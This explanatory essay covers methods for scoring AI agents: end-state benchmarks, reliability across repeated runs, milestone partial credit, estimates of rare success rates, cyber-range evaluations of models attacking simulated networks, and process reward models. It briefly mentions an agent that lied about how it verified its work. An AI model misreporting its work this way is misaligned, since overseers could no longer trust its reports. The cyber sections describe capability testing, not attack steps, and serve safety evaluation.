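Microsoft's ThinkingBox gives no partial credit. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools to look up and change records. When the run ends, a program compares the database with the correct end state. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is the product of all the checks, so one wrong, missing or extra change fails the run.

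Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent must add the request to the booking, close the support ticket with the right resolution, and tell the guest that the room is subject to availability. If the agent fails only to close the ticket, a checklist would score the run 2/3, while ThinkingBox multiplies the three scores (1 × 0 × 1) and gives it 0.

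Under this strict standard, 79,853 runs across 12 models failed, and in 81% of them the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. These runs would have looked finished to anyone who read only the final message and the list of tool calls. In 43% of failures, the database contained an unwanted extra change. Milestones usually miss these changes because they list what an agent should do, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 office-software tasks, also catches unwanted changes by comparing snapshots of the whole environment taken before and after the run.

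However, an end-state test misses misconduct that does not change the records. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the agent's final message does not affect the score, so an agent that did the work correctly but lied about how it had checked the work, like the pipeline agent, would pass. ThinkingBox also allows only one correct end state for each task. Its designers left out tasks with several defensible outcomes, which makes grading more reliable but removes the cases where an agent would most need judgment.

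### Occasional and repeated success

Every model attempted each ThinkingBox task 20 times, starting from the same records each time. This makes it possible to count the tasks that a model can sometimes do and those it can always do. The results for four of the 18 models were:

| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
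| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 of the 507 tasks, failed all 20 on 106, and had mixed results on only 160. It passed all 20 runs on so many tasks because its successes were concentrated on the same ones. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 runs of a given task about three times in 10,000, so probably on none of the 507. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks.

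GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look almost equal on single runs, but they suit different users. A company that lets an agent change customers' records unsupervised should prefer GPT-6 Astra, because it had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. Somebody who can make 20 attempts, check them all and keep the best should prefer Kimi-K3. An attacker who can retry unnoticed also needs only one success, so a test that requires repeated success could make a model look less dangerous than it is. Reliability matters much more if one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

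The rate at which an agent succeeds on every run of a task is also meaningless without the number of runs. The chances of success multiply across runs, as they do across the steps of a task, so an agent that looks reliable over five runs may look unreliable over 20.

Evaluators can also combine partial credit with retries. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) adapts AgentBoard's progress rate to conversations with users, and one of its measures takes an agent's best progress across several attempts. An agent that made progress of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 would score 0.9. This score shows how far the agent can get, which may be much further than it usually gets.

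### Two agents under four rules

Suppose that two agents each attempt five repair jobs. Every job has ten equally weighted milestones, and the tenth is a correct final result. The agents reach these numbers of milestones:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Agent A either finishes a job or gets almost nowhere, while Agent B always gets at least halfway. Four rules give these average scores:

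| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final result only | **0.40** | 0.20 |
| Share of milestones | 0.48 | **0.64** |
| TheAgentCompany's formula | **0.44** | 0.42 |
| Pass mark of 60% of milestones | 0.40 | **0.60** |

Each agent wins twice, but Agent A's lead under TheAgentCompany's formula depends on the size of the bonus for finishing. If the bonus made up less than 44% of the score instead of half, Agent B would win. Xu and colleagues explain that they wanted a strong incentive to finish tasks, which is a good reason to have a bonus but not a reason to choose 50% over 40%.

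A pass mark turns partial credit back into pass or fail. The two runs in which Agent B reached six milestones count as complete successes at a pass mark of 60%. Raising the pass mark to 70% would cut B's score from 0.60 to 0.20 for the same work.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) shows the same kind of reversal. It uses rubrics to grade 138 tasks in areas such as game development, coding and research, and an agent passes a task if its work meets at least 60% of the rubric. Claude-4.5-Opus had a higher average score than GLM-4.6 (47.7% versus 38.6%), but a lower pass rate when the agents could get up to one round of feedback (15.6% versus 28.1%). This can happen when a model scores very well on some tasks but falls just short of the 60% threshold on many others.

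The reversal may still be due to chance. The tasks belong to 32 scenarios, and every pass rate that Li, Shi and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/32. If these rates are the share of scenarios passed, GLM-4.6 passed nine and Claude-4.5-Opus passed five. A difference of four out of 32 is too small to show which model would pass more often on a new set.

### Who sets the weights

In most of these designs, the people who wrote the tasks also decided what each part was worth. For TheAgentCompany, 20 students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks, and somebody who had not written them checked that the points were consistent. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, and one of the original paper's authors co-wrote it. AgentBoard's subgoals all count equally, as do the items on Qin and colleagues' checklists. Equal weights give the most influence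 to whichever part of the task the writer, or the language model, divided most finely.

Designers who set weights usually base them on importance. Starace and colleagues state that their weights don't necessarily reflect a requirement's difficulty. Weighting by importance is a sensible way to judge the value of a piece of work, but it can give a lot of credit for steps that nearly every agent completes.

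Suppose the first five milestones of every job in the two-agent example are easy ones, such as reading the request and opening the right log file. If the evaluator removes them, Agent A has reached ten of the remaining 25 milestones, for a score of 0.40, and Agent B has reached seven, for a score of 0.28. Agent B loses its lead in share of milestones. The evaluator could also have widened that lead by adding easy milestones.

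Partial credit can hide large differences in success when most of it is easy to get. In AgentBoard's online-shopping tasks, the progress rate measured how closely the agent's current state matched the goal. GPT-4 scored 76.5% and Lemur-70b, a much weaker model, scored 71.8%, but GPT-4 completed 39.0% of the tasks and Lemur-70b only 11.6%. Almost any agent could get most of the way to the right product, so a threefold difference in success produced a gap of less than five points in progress rate. Scoring simulated cyberattacks by steps completed can have the same problem.

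An evaluator could instead weight steps by difficulty, for example by giving more credit for steps that fewer agents pass. That would separate strong agents better. But the weights would have to change whenever agents improved, so scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

### Routes the milestones miss

Milestones also require the evaluator to predict how an agent will do the task. In the pipeline example, an agent might read the import script first, notice that it can't parse an apostrophe, and fix the fault without listing the missing orders. It would miss the milestone for identifying them and, under TheAgentCompany's formula, lose the bonus for completing every milestone. Even though its repair was perfect, it would score 0.42, the same as the reckless agent whose repair failed.

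AgentBoard dealt with this partly by changing the tasks. It edited about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one possible sequence of subgoals, although agents could still take detours between them. In some science experiments, it rewrote the instructions to specify which tools to use and which rooms to explore. This makes the scores fair, but it gives an agent no chance to find a better method. Qin and colleagues have a neater solution for runs that pass. If the official test covers an item and the run passes the test, the item counts as satisfied regardless of the judge model's verdict. Failed runs, where partial credit matters most, get no such correction.

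Microsoft says it ignores the order of tool calls because a test that required one particular sequence would fail some agents for no good reason. In the hotel example, an agent might look at the support ticket before the booking, or skip a customer profile it doesn't need.

Sometimes, though, doing the job well includes doing the steps in the right order. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn visual designs into working web pages, using procedures written by experienced engineers. For example, a judge can check in the transcript whether the agent recorded the design's shared settings in a file before it built any components. An agent that does this afterwards might produce an identical page, so a score for the page alone would not show the difference. Gupta and Chandwani gave the agents the procedure in advance, so none lost marks for breaking a rule it hadn't been given.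 *LH-Bench* also scores the process and the finished page separately, each from 1 to 5, so a reader who doesn't care about the procedure can ignore that score.

Milestones can be too loose as well as too strict. In one of TheAgentCompany's tasks, an agent had to ask a particular colleague a question but couldn't find that person on the company's chat server, so it gave another user the colleague's name. A milestone that checked only the recipient's name would have given the agent the points.

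## Tests of whether milestones predict full success

If an agent fails a dangerous task in all 100 runs, its success rate could be zero, but it could also be 1%, since an agent with that rate has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row. That difference matters a lot if an attacker can make a thousand attempts. Milestones might help evaluators estimate the success rate, because agents reach some of them even in runs that fail. But this only works if progress through the milestones predicts the chance of finishing well enough.

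### Multiplying milestone success rates

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate success rates that are too low to measure directly. They start by running the whole task many times. If the agent never succeeds, they divide the task into milestones that it must reach in a fixed order. They then test each milestone separately, starting the agent in a state where the earlier ones are already complete, and multiply the success rates:

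P(whole task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2) × …

The formula assumes that the agent can finish only by reaching every milestone in order, but the milestones don't have to be equally hard or independent.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compares the method with subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often a structure will fail. They estimate the chances of a series of more common events that lead up to a collapse, rather than waiting for the rare collapse itself.

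Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent has a 5% chance of reaching the first and, if it does, a 5% chance of reaching the second. It completes the task in 0.25% of its runs, or one in 400. An evaluator who does 100 full runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success, and even a single success would give an estimate of 1%, four times too high. Only about five of the 100 runs would reach the first milestone and so provide any data on the second.

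With the milestone method, the evaluator runs the agent 100 times on the first milestone, then 100 times on the second, starting from states where the agent has reached the first. This takes about as much work as testing on the full task, since each trial covers only part of it. The evaluator can expect about five successes at each milestone, with about a 1% chance of seeing none at one or both. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one repetition of the evaluation to the next, is about nine and a half times lower.

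The milestone method reduces variance by replacing a product with a sum. For a success rate p and N full runs, the variance as a fraction of p² is (1/p − 1)/N, which is 399/N in this example. For the milestone method, it is roughly the sum of the same expression over the milestones, or (19 + 19)/N. The ratio is therefore 10.5, or about 9.6 with the small terms that the approximation leaves out. Højmark and colleagues proved that splitting a task this way never increases the variance, as long as the agent can succeed only by reaching the milestones.

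### A test on ten tasks

A low-variance estimate can still be wrong. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that agents could finish often enough to measure the real success rate. They chose ten, several adapted from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. In one, the agent works out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, and in another, who failed to give a present in a Secret Santa exchange. Each task had between two and eight milestones, and at each one the agent had to submit an intermediate answer, which a program checked.

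Højmark and colleagues ran every task 100 times from start to finish and tried every milestone 100 times. They started each trial of a later milestone from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used a human-written solution. Højmark and colleagues graded the full runs under two rules. The strict rule required the agent to submit every intermediate answer and the final answer correctly and in order. The looser rule required only a correct final answer.

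| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon to the Moon | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debug a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
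| Quantities of freon | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

The method did well under the strict rule. The measured success rate fell within the estimate's confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was editing a program twice, where the agent succeeded once in 100 runs. An agent with a true success rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time, so this miss could be due to chance.

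When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates were above the upper limit. The marathon and Collatz rates were less than two points over, which doesn't mean much because a rate measured from 100 runs can easily be off by four points. But on the food sales, freon and scavenger hunt tasks, the milestone estimate was 18 to 40 points too low.

The gap arises because the multiplication leaves out runs that succeed without reaching every milestone in order. On the scavenger hunt, 46 of the 100 runs got every answer right, and another 33 found the final answer without getting all the others right.

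These tasks should have suited the method, because the researchers picked tasks in which each part depended on the one before and told the agents when to submit each intermediate answer. By contrast, a crossword has no fixed order, and a programmer who faces several bugs in a large codebase can often start with any of them. Phuong and colleagues had struggled to define milestones for one of their own cybersecurity tasks. Their task of setting up a Bitcoin wallet fits the method better, because it is hard to imagine doing its steps in a different order.

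The error could be proportionally much larger when successes are rare. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of completing a task by the route the evaluator planned and a one in 100 chance of completing it by a route nobody thought of. The milestone method would put the success rate at about 0.01%, which is about a hundred times too low. More trials would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the estimate.

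### Where each trial starts

The method can also overestimate the success rate. On the task of editing a program twice, only seven of the first 100 attempts reached the first milestone, and they produced poor programs. Starting from those programs, the agent rarely reached the second milestone, and the overall estimate was 0.1%. When the researchers started the agent from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, higher than the measured rate under either rule. Both starting points met the first milestone, but the good solution led to a much higher estimate than the barely adequate ones.

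Human-written solutions may therefore give the agent a better start than it would have reached itself. Using the agent's own work avoids this, but when few attempts succeed, many trials have to start from the same few programs. If a hundred trials start from the same seven programs, the confidence interval is too narrow, because a flaw in one program affects many trials.

Automatic checks of intermediate answers can also help the agent by giving away part of the plan, because the evaluator has to tell the agent what to submit. This does no harm if the agent would have known what to do anyway. But if the hardest part of a dangerous project is working out which experiment to run, telling the agent to submit the results of that experiment does that part for it.

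The test's most serious limit is that it covers few rare successes. Apart from the program-editing task, the agents solved every task at least a fifth of the time under either rule, and the milestone method isn't needed for tasks solved that often. Checking an estimate of 0.1% properly would take thousands of full runs. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. Newer agents may find other routes more often, which would make the underestimates worse, though nobody can tell from these ten tasks.

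### Help from an expert

If an agent never gets past one of the milestones, the estimate is zero, which again gives the evaluator little information. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible messages, and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first message that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. An agent that needs little help will usually have a useful message near the top of the list.

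To turn this into a success rate, the method multiplies one factor for each choice. If the expert picks message number i, the factor is 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first message gives 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. Over an endless list, these factors add to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. In information theory, a choice with that probability carries log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and Phuong and colleagues used this to measure the expert's help. If the expert picks the first message, then the third, then the first again, the agent's estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

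The expert method halves an agent's estimated success rate at every milestone, even when the agent needs no help. In the repeated doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5 solved the task 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, which is 1/2 multiplied by itself over eight milestones (1/256).

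The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks and ranked them in the wrong order. Editing a program twice, by far the hardest task, had an estimated success rate of 0.8%, twice the estimate for the doubling task. The highest estimate was 13.8%, for a task that the agent solved about three-quarters of the time. The researchers had left out expert-guided runs that failed, which should have raised the estimates, if anything.

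Højmark and colleagues explain the error using importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. A researcher changes the odds so that the event happens more often, then multiplies each result by a factor that corrects for the change. Here the expert changes the odds. If almost any message the model might write would work, the expert barely changes them and the factor should be close to 1, but the expert method never uses a factor above 1/2.

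A better conversion from bits to success rates would not solve the problem. Suppose that after fixing a bug, the agent also has to print "hello world" ten times, in separate steps. The true success rate barely changes, but the estimate falls by a factor of at least 1,024. By adding enough of these trivial steps, an evaluator could make an easy task have exactly as many bits as a hard one, so no formula could give the right success rate for both from bits alone.

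The researchers also tried a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert counts how many of the possible messages make progress, and the agent continues from the best one. If six out of ten messages make progress, the step gets a success rate of about 0.6, and an easy step gets a rate close to 1. On eight of the ten tasks, the resulting estimate was within ten percentage points of the agent's success rate under the strict rule. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was still too low on eight of the ten tasks. On the freon task, it was 24%, although the agent found the answer in 91% of runs.

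The method can also underestimate the agent's chance of success because it counts a wasted message as a failure, although the agent might recover in its next one. It can overestimate that chance because it always continues from the best message, which makes later steps easier than normal. An expert also has to read every message at every step, which limits how many runs an evaluator can do.

Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing other methods for rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which biochemists use to simulate how proteins bind. A program runs many simulations at once, copies the ones that get further, thins out the rest and adjusts the remaining simulations' weights to keep the total probability correct. This looks promising for agents because milestones would only determine which runs are copied or dropped, and an agent that finished by an unexpected route would still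 count. The evaluator would need to be able to copy the whole test environment mid-run.

### Thirty-two steps

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has seen agents go from partial to full success on much longer tasks. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for agents to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents the network of a small, weakly defended company. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates it would take a human about 20 hours.

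The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a cyber range and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of its ten runs.

If a finished run counts as 32 steps, Mythos Preview's three successes account for 96 of its 220 steps. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, two more than Opus 4.6's average. The finished runs contributed nearly five steps of the six-step gain in the average, and the rest came from unfinished runs getting further.

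One would expect this if The Last Ones had a bottleneck near the middle, with easier steps after it. The average isn't enough to confirm that, since seven runs that average 18 steps might have stopped anywhere from step 5 to step 31.

Before April, the 16-step average was a reason to expect a full success soon, perhaps even from Opus 4.6. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a failed step ended the run, an agent that passed 16 on average would have a 95.3% chance of passing each step and would finish 22% of its runs. By the same calculation, an agent that averaged 22 steps would finish 46%. The actual results were none out of ten for Opus 4.6 and three out of ten for Mythos Preview. Both are lower than predicted, which also fits a bottleneck, although with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

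The number of finished runs would have given no warning. Ten runs is also a small sample. An agent that finishes a quarter of its runs has about a 6% chance of finishing none out of ten, and one that finishes a tenth has about a 35% chance. Average steps were more informative at that point, but they were not enough to predict whether the next model would finish occasionally or never.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon produced similar results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 finished two of its ten runs, while the institute later reported three. Two models with about the same average therefore finished about equally often, which is mild evidence that the average predicts full success. The average includes the finished runs, which weakens this evidence.

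The later figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The institute had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The difference between three and six could be luck, but the institute also saw stronger results elsewhere. It warned that a later version of the same model can change its estimates.

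A late warning leaves little time to prepare. In July the AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading models that anyone can download matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also holds for full attacks, people will be able to download a model that can carry one out only months after a closed model first succeeds.

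Evaluators could get a better warning by combining the two approaches. They could start an agent just past the point where most of its runs stop, as in the milestone method, and see whether it can complete the rest. If it usually can, a model that gets past that obstacle will probably finish. If it fails again a few steps later, full success is probably further away. The furthest point that any run reaches also matters, since one run that stops at step 31 is more worrying than ten that stop at step 16.

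### Steps of unequal difficulty

The institute's other range in these tests, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but it remained unsolved in April, when models finished the 32-step range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in three of ten runs.

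The record of partial progress also showed where the original Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so, as the AI Security Institute pointed out, its failure gave little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden this, and a reader might have concluded from the test's name that the model was bad at industrial systems.

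If steps differ this much, evaluators need some measure of how hard each one is. *Introducing SOLVE+* describes one attempt by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Before any model takes the test, the test's writers score every step for difficulty in up to five skills, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and give the whole scenario a separate score for planning. A score below 4 means that a newcomer to security research could do the work, and a score of 9 or more means that it calls for one of the best people in the field.

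Each extra point represents a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. If a scenario has n steps with scores s₁ to sₙ, its total is

planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest steps dominate this total. Because of the n − 1 term, steps with a score of 0 add nothing. The same logarithm combines the skills within each step, so a step that requires two skills at level 3.0 scores 3.7, not 6.0.

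Irregular applied the system to a ten-step scenario based on public reports about a Russian hacking group. The two hardest steps scored 3.4 and 3.0, while another scored 0.8. With a planning score of 4.2, the whole scenario scored 5.4. A newcomer could complete any single step, but the whole operation would take an experienced researcher.

Each of these steps is worth a tenth of the task in a simple count, but in the sum inside the logarithm, the two hardest steps (7 and 8) make up about half of the total and the easy one about 1%. Under the simple count, an agent that stopped after step 6 would get 60% for progress without attempting either of the hardest steps.

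The scores are judgments about how hard a step is for people, and agents find different things hard. The formula is also an assumption. It rates ten steps at level 3.0 with no planning at about 5.3, as hard as one intermediate step, but Irregular's worked example does not test whether this is true for any agent. Irregular calls SOLVE+ an early version and has asked for comments. One check would be to compare the step scores with how often agents pass each step.

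### Separate skills and complete attacks

Many evaluations test the skills for an attack one at a time, and a model can pass half of the hardest of these tests without completing an attack. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks of this kind, and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%. GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 finished it in two or three runs out of ten.

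Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the same problem. Models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. Irregular therefore tests at three levels: a single task, one path through an attack, and a full campaign with several possible paths. Irregular argues that single-task tests underestimate the risk because they hide these failures. The opposite seems true, at least for an agent working alone, because hiding an agent's failures makes it look more capable than it is.

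Testing skills separately is a riskier way to predict full success than the milestone method Højmark and colleagues used. Their agents began each trial with their own earlier work, including its flaws, and the estimates were accurate as long as success required every milestone. In separate tests, the agent never has to deal with its earlier mistakes, so multiplying the results could overestimate its chance of full success. It could also underestimate that chance, because the agent might have found another route through the full task.

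Two ranges are too few to show which error is larger. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds simulated networks by linking existing tests of single vulnerabilities. The researchers built 1,148 networks based on 287 different attack chains and found a "substantial gap" between the initial break-in and carrying an attack through several machines. Early milestones therefore seem to be a poor guide to later ones. The researchers also collected 5,541 records of agent runs and demonstrations with the milestones marked. Someone could use data like this to repeat the ten-task test at a much larger scale.

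### A range with no planned route

Milestones are much harder to define when the evaluator does not know how an agent could break in. The institute spent five months building a better-defended network for a range called Zero Energy, and deliberately did not plant a route into it. It had listed the steps in advance for The Last Ones, but could not do so for Zero Energy because an agent would have to find its own route.

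The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not apply to the versions the public can use.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was limited against well-defended targets and worse at tasks that require coherent reasoning over a long time. This fairly described GPT-5.6 Sol but did not predict what OpenAI's next models would do. The head of the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

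Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, which made the range easier. The error does not seem to explain the difference between the models, since nothing suggests that it helped only the newer ones. The institute also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its score of zero does not show how far it got.

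When a model succeeds in every run, neither its success rate nor its milestone score can improve, but time and cost can still show progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful attack for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

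## Experiments with models that reward each step

Researchers can compare scoring rules rigorously by training two copies of a model on different scores and then giving both the same test. Many of these experiments use a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict how good a piece of work is. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps or the conduct of the whole run.

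### What reward models learn

Early experiments used school mathematics. Suppose two adults and three children visit a museum where tickets cost $12 per adult and $7 per child, and they pay with a $100 bill. A model calculates their change in four steps: the adults' tickets cost $24, the children's tickets cost $28, the total is $52, and the change is $48. The second step is wrong because the children's tickets cost $21, so the correct change is $55.

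A program labels this solution for an outcome reward model by comparing the final answer with the answer key, and it gives the whole solution a 0. For a process reward model, somebody has to judge each step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common rule, in which annotators look for the first significant error, a step that is incorrect or that makes the right answer unreachable unless somebody revises it. They label every step before the error as correct, and the error and every step after it as incorrect. The labels here are 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the third step adds 24 and 28 correctly.

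Training fits a process reward model's predictions to the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each step of a new solution a probability of being free of errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. The product falls as solutions get longer, just as the success rate falls on longer tasks. A solution with twenty steps at 0.97 each scores 0.54, while one with five steps at 0.90 each scores 0.59. Some researchers use the lowest step score instead, which would rank the twenty-step solution higher.

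Developers can use the scores to choose among attempts, for example by having a model write 100 solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high rewards.

### From human labels to automatic ones

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Their best models got 12.7% of final answers wrong, down from a previous best of 16.8%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Feedback on final answers was enough to make wrong answers rare, and it required fewer labels. A low rate of faulty reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that approximated it. Uesato and colleagues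 concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete test of the result, and that process feedback suits most others.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder competition problems, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each reward model to choose one solution per problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, which could explain part of the gap between them. But the process reward model also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

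Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with automatic ones. The method stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times from there, and counts how many of these continuations reach the right answer. The results for the museum problem might look like this:

| Step | Continuations that reach $55 | Share | Label if one success is enough | Human label |
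|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adults cost $24 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| The children cost $28 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| The total is $52 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The change is $48 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one continuation after the second step, the model corrected the mistake. If a single success is enough for a label of 1, the wrong step counts as correct. An automatic label therefore measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from that point, which is related to whether the step is correct but not the same. A correct step would get a 0 if the model couldn't follow it up.

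The labels were still useful. Reinforcement learning with *Math-Shepherd*'s step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school math problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Using the reward model to choose among the trained model's answers raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. The first two gains are measured against the same model before reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the step rewards.

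### Steps that change the world

An agent's action is often harder to judge than a step in mathematics, which is right or wrong whatever happens next. The pipeline agent from the first section began by searching the logs and found no errors. The search was sensible, but it made no progress toward the repair that a milestone would show. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in agent tasks it is not clear-cut whether a single action is correct, so researchers have to estimate this from how runs turn out. *PRO-Step* (2026) adds that when a model looks things up as it reasons, a grader has to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it.

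*Math-Shepherd*'s method also takes a lot of computation on long runs. Continuing a 50-step run eight times from every step takes about as much computation as 200 complete runs. Each continuation also has to start from an exact copy of the environment at that step, reflecting any records the agent has already changed or deleted.

A cheaper and more common approach is to run the same task several times and compare the results. One such method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two runs out of eight succeed, every action in those two gets a credit of 1.7, and every action in the other six gets −0.6. If all eight fail, every action gets zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When an agent solves a task 1% of the time, all eight runs fail in 92% of groups.

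GRPO also penalizes good actions in failed runs. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on simulated household tasks. Among actions that agents took in identical situations in different runs, more than 40% earned credit in some runs and were penalized in others at the worst point in training. Between 39% and 47% of all runs reached at least one milestone and then failed, so they received the same zero reward as runs that achieved nothing.

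### Dividing the credit

Wang and colleagues' solution, BEACON, splits each run at its milestones. An action t steps before the next milestone gets a fixed reward multiplied by 0.95 to the power t. The action that completes the milestone gets the full reward, and an action ten steps earlier gets 60% of it. Actions after the last milestone get nothing. BEACON compares these rewards only among runs that reached the same milestone, then adds the usual GRPO credit for the final result.

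Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, reward the conduct of a whole coding run instead. For each bug, a model writes a rubric covering which files the agent should look at, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids pointless repeated tests, and how many steps it should need. The process reward model learns from pairs of runs. In some pairs only one run passed the tests, and in others a judge model preferred one run's conduct. If s is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, a run earns

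w × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × s

where w is between 0.5 and 1. If w is 0.8, a failed run earns at most 0.2 and a successful one at least 0.8, so even the clumsiest success earns more than the most elegant failure.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores every action of agents that search for answers, such as the founding date of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. The reward model writes three criteria for each action and scores the action from −1 to 1. The researchers train it so that the scores in a run add up to the final reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A successful run might get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a failed run 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. After a warm-up on scores written by GPT-5.4, the reward model needs no labels for individual steps. It keeps learning alongside the agent, whose mistakes change as it improves.

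### How much the extra rewards helped

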